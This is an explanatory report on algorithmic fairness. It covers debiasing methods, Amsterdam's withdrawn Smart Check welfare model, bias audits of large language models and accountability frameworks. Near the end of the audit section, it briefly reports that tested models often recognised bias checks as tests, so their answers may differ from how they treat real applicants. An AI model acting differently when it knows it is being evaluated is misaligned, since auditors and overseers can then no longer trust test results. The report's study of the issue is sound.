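Averaged over six tasks, the traditional methods left gaps 48% to 60% smaller than the prompt methods did, depending on the measure, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 and three other stronger models on the census tasks did not change the overall result, though none of the replacements was among the strongest models by the end of 2026. Li and colleagues ran each test only three times, and two of the researchers had helped develop correlation tuning.

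Earlier studies had reported better results for language models. Li and colleagues trace much of the difference to test sets with equal numbers of each combination of group and outcome. When they switched from such a test set to a random sample of the census data, the average gap in favourable predictions rose by 138%. Even a perfect model's gap would rise, from zero to 20 points, because 31% of men and 11% of women in the data have a high income. The gap in true positive rates rose by 50%, but part of that may be noise. The random samples had 512 people, and even if half were women, only about 28 of those women would have had a high income.

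Fine-tuning, which trains the language model further on all the available records, helped more than putting examples in the prompt. Each run cost about $8 and took about an hour, but fine-tuning was not significantly fairer than the traditional methods in any comparison.

### Levelling down

Most of these comparisons report overall accuracy and the gap between groups, but not the results for each group. They can therefore miss levelling down, in which a method narrows the gap by making results worse for the better-off group, or for every group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down results from measuring fairness only as a difference between groups. As evidence that it happens, they cite work on image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues (2022).

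Take a cancer-screening model that finds 90 of 100 cancers in group A and 70 of 100 in group B. There are two simple ways to make the true positive rates equal:

| | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Change in false alarms | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cut-off for group B | 90 | 90 | +60 | +40 |
| Raise the cut-off for group A | 70 | 70 | −5 | +15 |

Both reduce the gap to zero, so they score the same on the fairness measure. An algorithm also designed to keep total errors low will choose the second, which misses 20 more cancers in group A and finds no additional ones in group B. In practice, algorithms usually combine the two.

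Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to levelling down, meaning losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. If a clinic can follow up only a fixed number of patients, finding more cancers in group B may mean finding fewer in group A. This transfers a benefit from one group to the other, so it is not levelling down. The same applies to an employer with a fixed number of vacancies. The researchers accept that levelling down could be justified in principle, but argue that developers rarely do the measurement or analysis needed to justify it.

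Their remedy is to require a minimum detection rate for every group instead of equal rates. If the screening model must find at least 85% of cancers in each group, the developer lowers group B's cut-off until it does and leaves group A's alone. A gap of 5 points remains, and more healthy people in group B get false alarms, but no cancer goes undetected just to make the rates equal. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and if the model has poor information about group B, meeting it may produce an unacceptable number of false alarms.

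Levelling down therefore results from the chosen objective, and fairness methods can avoid it. Making a model perform worse for better-off groups does not improve its score on Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group objective. Xiao and colleagues found that, across ten tasks, correlation tuning raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 17.5% on average while cutting three measures of disparity by about half.

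### Old datasets and doubtful labels

Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of fairness papers use three datasets or fewer. The most popular ones have serious faults:

- The census income data date from 1994.
- The German credit data contain 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975. Friedler and colleagues worked out each person's sex from another column, but a later examination found that errors in the coding make this impossible to do accurately.
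- The firefighter data come from the exam in *Ricci v. DeStefano* and cover 118 people. The label depends only on whether the combined exam score was at least 70, and Saini and colleagues left the dataset out because most models fitted it perfectly.
- The COMPAS data have measurement errors, and some inputs give away the outcome.

Cruz and Hardt refused to use the COMPAS and German data for these reasons, but Li and colleagues and Saini and colleagues were still using COMPAS in 2025 and 2026. COMPAS also makes the methods look better than other datasets do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fairness methods kept performance particularly well on COMPAS. They attributed this to its nearly equal numbers of people with and without a new arrest.

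Even a few wrong labels can make a fairness score unreliable. In the earlier example, the recruiters marked 30 people in group B "hire", and the model selects about 26 people from the group, including 21 of those 30. Its measured true positive rate is 70%. If the recruiters wrongly marked six good applicants "reject", the real rate could be anywhere from 58% (21 of 36), if the model missed all six, to 72% (26 of 36), if it selected five of them. The selection rate stays at 26% because it does not depend on the labels.

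*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reports the same pattern on 14 common datasets, where small amounts of measurement bias could make a model's fairness score meaningless. Demographic parity was more robust than measures that use the recorded outcome. Among those measures, the ones that compare how reliable flags are across groups were more sensitive to biased outcomes than the ones that compare error rates. Robustness is not a reason to prefer demographic parity, since a stable score can still measure the wrong thing.

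A better test would train models on biased labels and evaluate them against sound ones, but few datasets contain both. Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital records do, because they include patients' illnesses as well as the cost of their care. Lenders and Calders built a dataset with biased and fairer labels in 2023. Chen and colleagues also wanted to test systems in use, but found none with public code and data, because organisations keep them private for legal and privacy reasons.

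## Did retraining make Amsterdam's welfare model fair?

In January 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code and documents behind Smart Check, the city's model for screening welfare applications. According to the newsroom's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, similar requests elsewhere had taken months or years, but Amsterdam released everything at once. City officials had worked hard to make the model fair and were confident they had succeeded.

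Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, but the applicants may have to wait longer for their money. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam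 Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### The model and its first results

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be proxies for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the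 flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with this data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

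The city chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, which is the fraction of a whole group that is wrongly flagged. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate, because the city only has to check the people it flagged.

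The original model had these results:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% |

As with COMPAS, the direction of the bias depends on the measure. The model was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants, and more likely to flag them wrongly, but a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants was wrong.

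Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of its applications that did not need investigating, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants. Because these proportions differ, equal false positive shares would not have meant equal treatment for people with sound applications. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. All these figures depend on investigators' judgements about which applications were sound.

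The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

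### What retraining changed

The city responded with a form of reweighing. Cases worth investigating counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one. For cases not worth investigating, the city did the reverse.

Retraining worked on the measure the city had chosen. The false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

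Other disparities remained or grew. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city did not know this because it had not checked results for parents.

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot equalise all the fairness measures at once, but it can narrow several gaps together, for instance if its predictions improve. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The city could at least have looked for a model that did less harm to parents.

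### The pilot

In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the retrained model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register lists it as April to July.

The disparities were now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and they were about as likely as before to find a real problem.

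Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. According to the Pulitzer Center story, they did. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced them, so the city could no longer compare the model's bias with theirs.

### Why the disparity may have reversed

A cut-off set too low probably explains much of the rise in investigations. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of ordinary applications were worth investigating, and the two sets were otherwise alike. Ordinary applications would then include about 13 cases not worth investigating for every one that was, compared with one in the training data. An application with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, not 56%. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low and says raising it would have been easy. But a low cut-off does not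 by itself explain why the extra errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch applicants.

The applicants may also have changed, since the pilot began more than a year after the last of the test applications. But a lower proportion of unsound applications would not, by itself, explain the result, because it would have pushed the nationality gap the other way. Suppose retraining had given both groups a false positive share of 14%, in data where 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applications were sound. The false positive rates would be 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. If those rates stayed the same in the pilot but 93% of applications in both groups were sound, the false positive shares would be about 33% and 25%. The change would have had to be more specific, such as an increase in Dutch applicants whose applications were sound but who had a history of benefits or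 several registered addresses. Nobody has published evidence of such a change.

Inconsistent labels could produce the same pattern even if the model's behaviour had not changed. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator finds nothing. If investigators mistakenly upheld 18% of the wrong flags on men and none of those on women, women would appear 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged even if the model treated both sexes identically. The pilot's pattern also matches the one the city had found among its caseworkers, which would make sense if both partly reflected how investigators judge different groups. But this is speculation, because the city did not have several investigators judge the same cases independently and compare their answers.

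There may also have been too few applicants to show a reversal. Suppose 800 of the applicants were men and 800 were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would be 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be 2.1 standard errors, which is just large enough to be unlikely by chance. Any comparison involving a smaller group would be less certain. Several gaps reversed together, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because each comparison groups the same applicants differently.

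The 22% figure therefore describes what happened in the pilot, but it is not enough to show that the model was biased against women without the size of each group and the number of wrong flags in each. The apparent success of retraining calls for the same caution, because the city also judged it on a limited set of cases.

The exact figures also warrant caution. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for eight groupings, including sex, citizenship and parenthood. The newsroom saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the retrained model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Even so, this arrangement let outsiders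 discover the effect on parents without seeing anyone's file.

### Objections and the decision to stop

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its objections led them to use fewer features and drop age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

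The council could only advise, and the city went ahead. A later city guide, *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (openresearch.amsterdam), presents the council's "valuable input" as an example of citizen participation without mentioning that the council had asked for the project to end. The city abolished the council in January 2024, citing an evaluation which found that the system was not working properly. The published decision did not link the move to Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

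Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected specifically to reweighing. He warned that it might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave bias against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also objected to judging people by data on past behaviour, a problem that changing the weights could not fix. Elected city councillors had even less influence than the advisers, because they learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work.

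The project team knew that the pilot results were bad but wanted more time, perhaps another 12 months, to test and refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown such bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

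### Whether stopping counts as success

The city's supporters see this as how a responsible experiment should end. De Koning had valued the project because the city set out to see whether the model worked. The city tested the model, disclosed it publicly, measured the results and withdrew it before it could affect many more people. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

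The critics saw the failure as confirmation that the city should never have started. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, thought the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person, and worried that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions such as when profiling is justified. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. In June 2026, Amnesty International went further, calling for a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and urging public bodies to stop using them at once (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*).

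The model led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding problems, so it failed at its main purpose. That was reason enough to stop, whether or not the reversal was real, because even equal error rates would not have justified the extra intrusion. The pilot was too short to show whether a model with a better cut-off could have done the job.

Stopping the model did not make the process fairer either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers its own analysis had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council apparently drafted in 2024, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent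 bias because everyone has some. He announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affected enforcement. Random checks would also show how often applications are sound among people no caseworker has singled out, which Smart Check's training data could not show.

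## Do the methods carry over to large language models?

Smart Check made one kind of decision about one city's welfare applicants, whereas different customers may use the same large language model to screen résumés, assess patients or recommend loans. The model's developer first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and then tunes it to follow instructions.

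This removes much of what the earlier methods need. Reweighing requires each record's group and label, but web pages seldom have either, and nobody can check billions of them. Demographic parity and equalized odds compare decisions, and the developer of a general-purpose model has none to compare. The developer also doesn't know who the applicants or patients will be, so it can't work out their base rates. A deployer with its own labelled records can still apply the older methods. On tabular data, these generally left smaller gaps between groups than prompting a language model did.

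### Filtering and rewriting the text

Developers can remove objectionable text before training. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find sentences that attribute traits to a social group and score how strongly each one expresses a stereotype, then removed those with the highest scores. The filter agreed with human judgement on 80% of 134 sentences from real text.

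Filters can also remove text by the people a developer wants to protect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filtering disproportionately removes text in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

Another option is to add a copy of each sentence with the group swapped, so that "a plumber and his van" also appears as "a plumber and her van". The swap takes some care because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses the neighbouring words to choose between them. Its rules leave names and indirect clues to a person's group unchanged.

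Görge and colleagues compared simple swapping from word lists with a version that also checked grammar and facts. A human reviewer judged 100 sentences for each attribute:

| | Correct, simple | Correct, checked | Imbalance removed, simple | Imbalance removed, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

Gender is easier to swap than religion because many sentences contain a pronoun whose gender has nothing to do with their content. Writers seldom mention religion unless it matters, so swapping one religion for another often produces nonsense, and the checked version left nearly all sentences that mention religion unchanged.

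The researchers then fine-tuned three models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on the gender-balanced text. The two larger ones did better than the original models on several bias tests, but so did copies fine-tuned on similar text without swapping, and some of those copies did even better. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can therefore make an effect of extra training look like an effect of swapping. The experiment changed only the fine-tuning text, so it doesn't show what balancing the original training text would achieve.

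### Tuning on preferences

Developers also tune models on judgements about their responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies to gender bias, skips the reward model. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected one *y<sub>l</sub>*, it minimises

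$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the tuned model gives a response, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before tuning, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a number the developer sets. Minimising the expression makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

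The preferences can come from written principles instead of people. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model followed a written "constitution" to rank candidates in 200 hiring cases, once with a female name and once with a male one.

The DPO formula doesn't compare outcomes between groups, so any effect on a disparity depends on which responses the developer pairs. The preference data can also be biased. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* warns that annotators' prejudices and unrepresentative samples bias the reward model, which passes that bias to the tuned model.

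### Bias that preference tuning left in place

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, looked for racial bias that appears even when nobody mentions race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, paired each with a translation into standard American English, and measured which adjectives models associated with the writer. They also asked about African Americans directly. GPT-3 had no training on human feedback, while its successor GPT-3.5 did. This is how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2:

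| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging from dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

GPT-3.5 described African Americans as "brilliant" and "passionate" but associated the dialect with "lazy" and "aggressive". The small change in the second row was not statistically significant. The two models differed in more than human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, but the differences together did little to reduce negative associations with the dialect.

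The bias also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases like this, so the figures show that dialect can influence a decision but don't measure how much it would in practice. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know to look for open racism when they filter data and collect feedback, but not for prejudice against a dialect.

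Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a psychological test of unconscious associations. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests, for instance answering "not enough info" to 98% of questions that invited a stereotyped guess. But when asked to pair words with "black" or "white", it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Eight models tuned on human feedback showed associations that matched 19 of 21 stereotypes. Some of the racial associations may reflect the ordinary meanings of "black" and "white" as colours, since the associations were weaker with African names.

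Bai and colleagues also had models divide roles between two people. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. These biases were weaker than those in the word associations, but they appeared in a task where one candidate had to get the worse job.

Tuning also works less well when a model compares texts side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Each tweet had a version in standard English and one in another dialect. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to give both versions the score it had given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions' scores narrowed for about half the traits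 but widened for others, including intelligence. When it rated the versions side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight.

### Realistic details in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructing models not to discriminate can fail in realistic hiring settings. When they gave models this instruction and résumés that differed only in signs of race or sex, interview rates were almost equal. They then kept the instruction but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. These gaps all favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men.

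Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed this. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, and average the activations for each.
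2. Take the difference between the averages, rescaled to length 1, as a direction *u* that tracks race.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processes a résumé, move each activation *v* to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

If one group averages 1 along the direction and the other 3, every résumé ends up at 2. The rest of the activation stays the same.

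This brought every gap below 2.5 points. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit happens each time the model runs, not during training. It requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on open models. An employer that rents a closed model would need the developer to make the edit.

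### Which way the disparities run now

Audits of newer models mostly find small gaps in how they treat applicants with different names, and those gaps tend to favour groups usually considered disadvantaged. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applicants with identical profiles but typically Black or White names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a field experiment on large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues think changes in tuning explain the reversal, though a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about models of that generation.

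*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names had an advantage of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The study could not rule out small penalties when models ranked loan applicants or patients.

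Results are much worse when the clue to a person's race is dialect rather than a name. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models whether people seemed hireable. The share of "yes" answers rose by an average of 3 percentage points when a Black name replaced a White one, but fell by 31 points when an introduction was in African American English instead of standard English. The drop occurred in every model, though the dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see, and have overcorrected it in hiring.

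Lending shows a similar contrast. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real US mortgage applications and swapped a neighbourhood with many minority residents for a mostly White one of similar relative income, leaving everything else the same. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but 34.0% of the same applications with a White neighbourhood. A version fine-tuned for finance still had a gap of 13 percentage points.

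Instructions to ignore neighbourhood demographics did not reliably help. Another model, Mistral 7B, denied both versions about equally often but gave more reasons for denying the minority version, leaving those applicants with more to fix before reapplying. All four models were small, and the prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share outright, a detail a lender could leave out.

In medicine, the choice of model can affect treatment recommendations more than the patient's race does. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models on pain cases because US doctors have long undertreated minority patients' pain. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study remained statistically significant after correction across all the models, and the few differences that remained significant after correction within a single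 model favoured Black patients. Their estimates for opioids were less precise, and the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 points. However, the same White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

Other medical tests are less reassuring. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), the share of decisions that stayed the same when a patient's demographic details changed ranged from 25% to 97% across models. Some changes are random. Young and Matthews cite research in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their actions when given an identical prompt again, but that is far too little to explain the 75% of decisions that changed in the worst case. They also cite a triage audit that found harmful changes linked to homelessness and psychiatric history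 but not to race, which fits Törnberg's suggestion that developers fix what auditors check.

### How much a developer can guarantee

A developer's fix can carry over to a deployer's task, but usually with a weaker effect. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tuned three small models on questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the stereotyped answers 78% of the probability. DPO reduced this only to 75.5%, while the researchers' own method, which penalises any difference between the two answers' probabilities, reduced it to 53%.

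They then fine-tuned the models to make predictions from personal records, as a deployer might, without any further fairness method. These are the equalized-odds gaps between men and women for Llama, in percentage points:

| Task | Original model | After the developer's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Employment | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| German credit | 13.0 | 24.0 |

Across all three models and three fairness measures, 23 of 27 gaps narrowed, most only slightly. The German data are small and unreliable, so the large increase there may be noise. But on the two larger tasks, almost eliminating the stereotype in Llama's answers removed less than a tenth of its gap.

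The deployer's choice of cut-off can matter as much as the model. Suppose a model's scores follow the same bell curve in two groups, except that group A's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. An employer that accepts half of group B will accept 58% of group A, a ratio of 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. A more selective employer that accepts 5% of group B will accept 7.4% of group A, a ratio of 0.67, which fails. The developer can't tell whether the model will pass without knowing what share of applicants the employer will accept.

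Most of these audits also test only whether changing a name or neighbourhood changes the decision, which is narrower than measuring discriminatory outcomes. A model could pass such a test and still select 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, if the two groups' applications differ in the way the recruiters' marks did. A small preference for Black names also does not mean an employer will hire Black applicants at a higher rate.

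Even for the narrower question, a good result on one prompt or task may not apply to another. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that "an audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." The models they studied usually identified an obvious side-by-side test as a check for bias, so the models' answers may not show how they would treat ordinary applicants. A developer can test many likely uses and publish the results, but only the deployer can choose the final prompt and cut-off and record what happens to its own applicants.

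## What can accountability do that retraining cannot?

Retraining a model changes its future decisions, but it does not compensate people harmed by earlier versions, and it usually happens only if the organisation that controls the model wants it to. Holding that organisation accountable can lead to compensation for those people, new rules for how staff treat anyone the model flags, or an end to the model's use.

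### Actors and forums

Many researchers who study algorithms borrow their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who was concerned that new public bodies in the European Union did not have to answer for their conduct. Under his definition, an actor has an enforceable duty to explain its conduct to a body he calls a "forum" (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, 2022). The forum judges that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

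Much of what people call accountability lacks one of these parts. ProPublica questioned and judged COMPAS but could not impose consequences. A company that publishes its model's code offers at most an explanation, and the people who read it may have no power to act. Cooper and colleagues therefore consider transparency necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

Anyone who sets up an accountability relationship has to decide who answers to whom, for what, and under which obligations. These choices affect the remedy. Suppose a hiring model selects 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. If the employer answers to a regulator for the gap, retraining the model may be enough. If the employer answers to a qualified applicant from group B whom the model rejected, a fairer model next year does not help her. She needs someone to reconsider her application or compensate her. Demographic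 parity and equalized odds both describe groups, so a developer can satisfy either without identifying anyone the model wrongly rejected.

### Four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. She started from the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault of their own. Computing obscured both the cause and the fault, and Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability. In 2022, she and other researchers updated them for machine learning.

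Helen Nissenbaum called the first barrier to accountability "many hands". Different people define the problem, collect the data, choose the type of model, test it and run it, and some of them work for different companies. If an employer adapts a vendor's hiring tool, and the vendor built it on another company's language model, a gap between groups could come from the work of any of the three companies. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing such harms is difficult but possible, and that audits at each stage would make it easier than one audit at the end.

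Another barrier to accountability is treating errors as "bugs" that nobody can prevent. This excuse is more plausible in machine learning, where even a good model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer model that is 94% accurate, as its developers promised. If it examines 10,000 patients, the developers can describe all 600 errors as expected. But somebody decided that a 6% error rate was acceptable, and the average doesn't show which patients are misdiagnosed. If 300 of the errors are among 1,000 patients with dark skin, the model misdiagnoses 30% of those patients and about 3% of everyone else.

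People can also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet helps cause a death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues accuse Northpointe of blaming the mathematics in a similar way, because the company answered the charge of bias by pointing to the conflict between fairness measures. The conflict is real, but people at Northpointe and in the courts chose what COMPAS should predict and how to use its scores, and they can answer for those choices.

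The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies cite trade secrets to keep auditors out and use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. Some also blame the user, and Cooper and colleagues give the example of accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Autopilot.

Research on training methods has weakened some of these barriers. According to Cooper and colleagues, computer scientists built algorithms to correct discrimination when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable feature of machine learning. An error that seemed inevitable can look negligent once a remedy exists, so better training methods let a court or regulator demand more.

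### The instruments

A forum can act before a system harms anyone or afterwards:

| Instrument | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before use | To identify who could suffer harm and how to prevent it |
| Documentation | Before and during use | To record the data, the label and the reasons for each choice |
| Audit | Before or during use | To measure outcomes by group for someone outside the team |
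| Prohibition | Before or during use | To rule out a use, however well the model performs |
| Appeal | After a decision | To have one person's case reconsidered |
| Compensation | After harm | To make up for a person's losses |
| Liability | After harm | To make a particular party pay for it |
| Withdrawal | After harm | To prevent further decisions by the system |

An impact assessment, documentation or an audit may lead a developer to retrain the model, but none of them creates accountability if the organisation can file it away without anyone asking questions. An appeal or a prohibition can work even if the body deciding on it knows nothing about training methods.

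Liability can also give a company a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose spending €100,000 on a better label and more data would prevent 50 wrongful rejections, each costing the applicant €5,000. The fix costs less than the €250,000 of harm it prevents. But if applicants must prove the company was at fault, and only one in five can do so, the company expects to pay €50,000 and saves money by doing nothing.

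Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove fault, so the company would expect to pay the full €250,000 and have reason to make the fix. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability where so many people contribute to a system that blame is hard to assign. The incentive is strongest when victims know the system wronged them, but many rejected applicants never find out.

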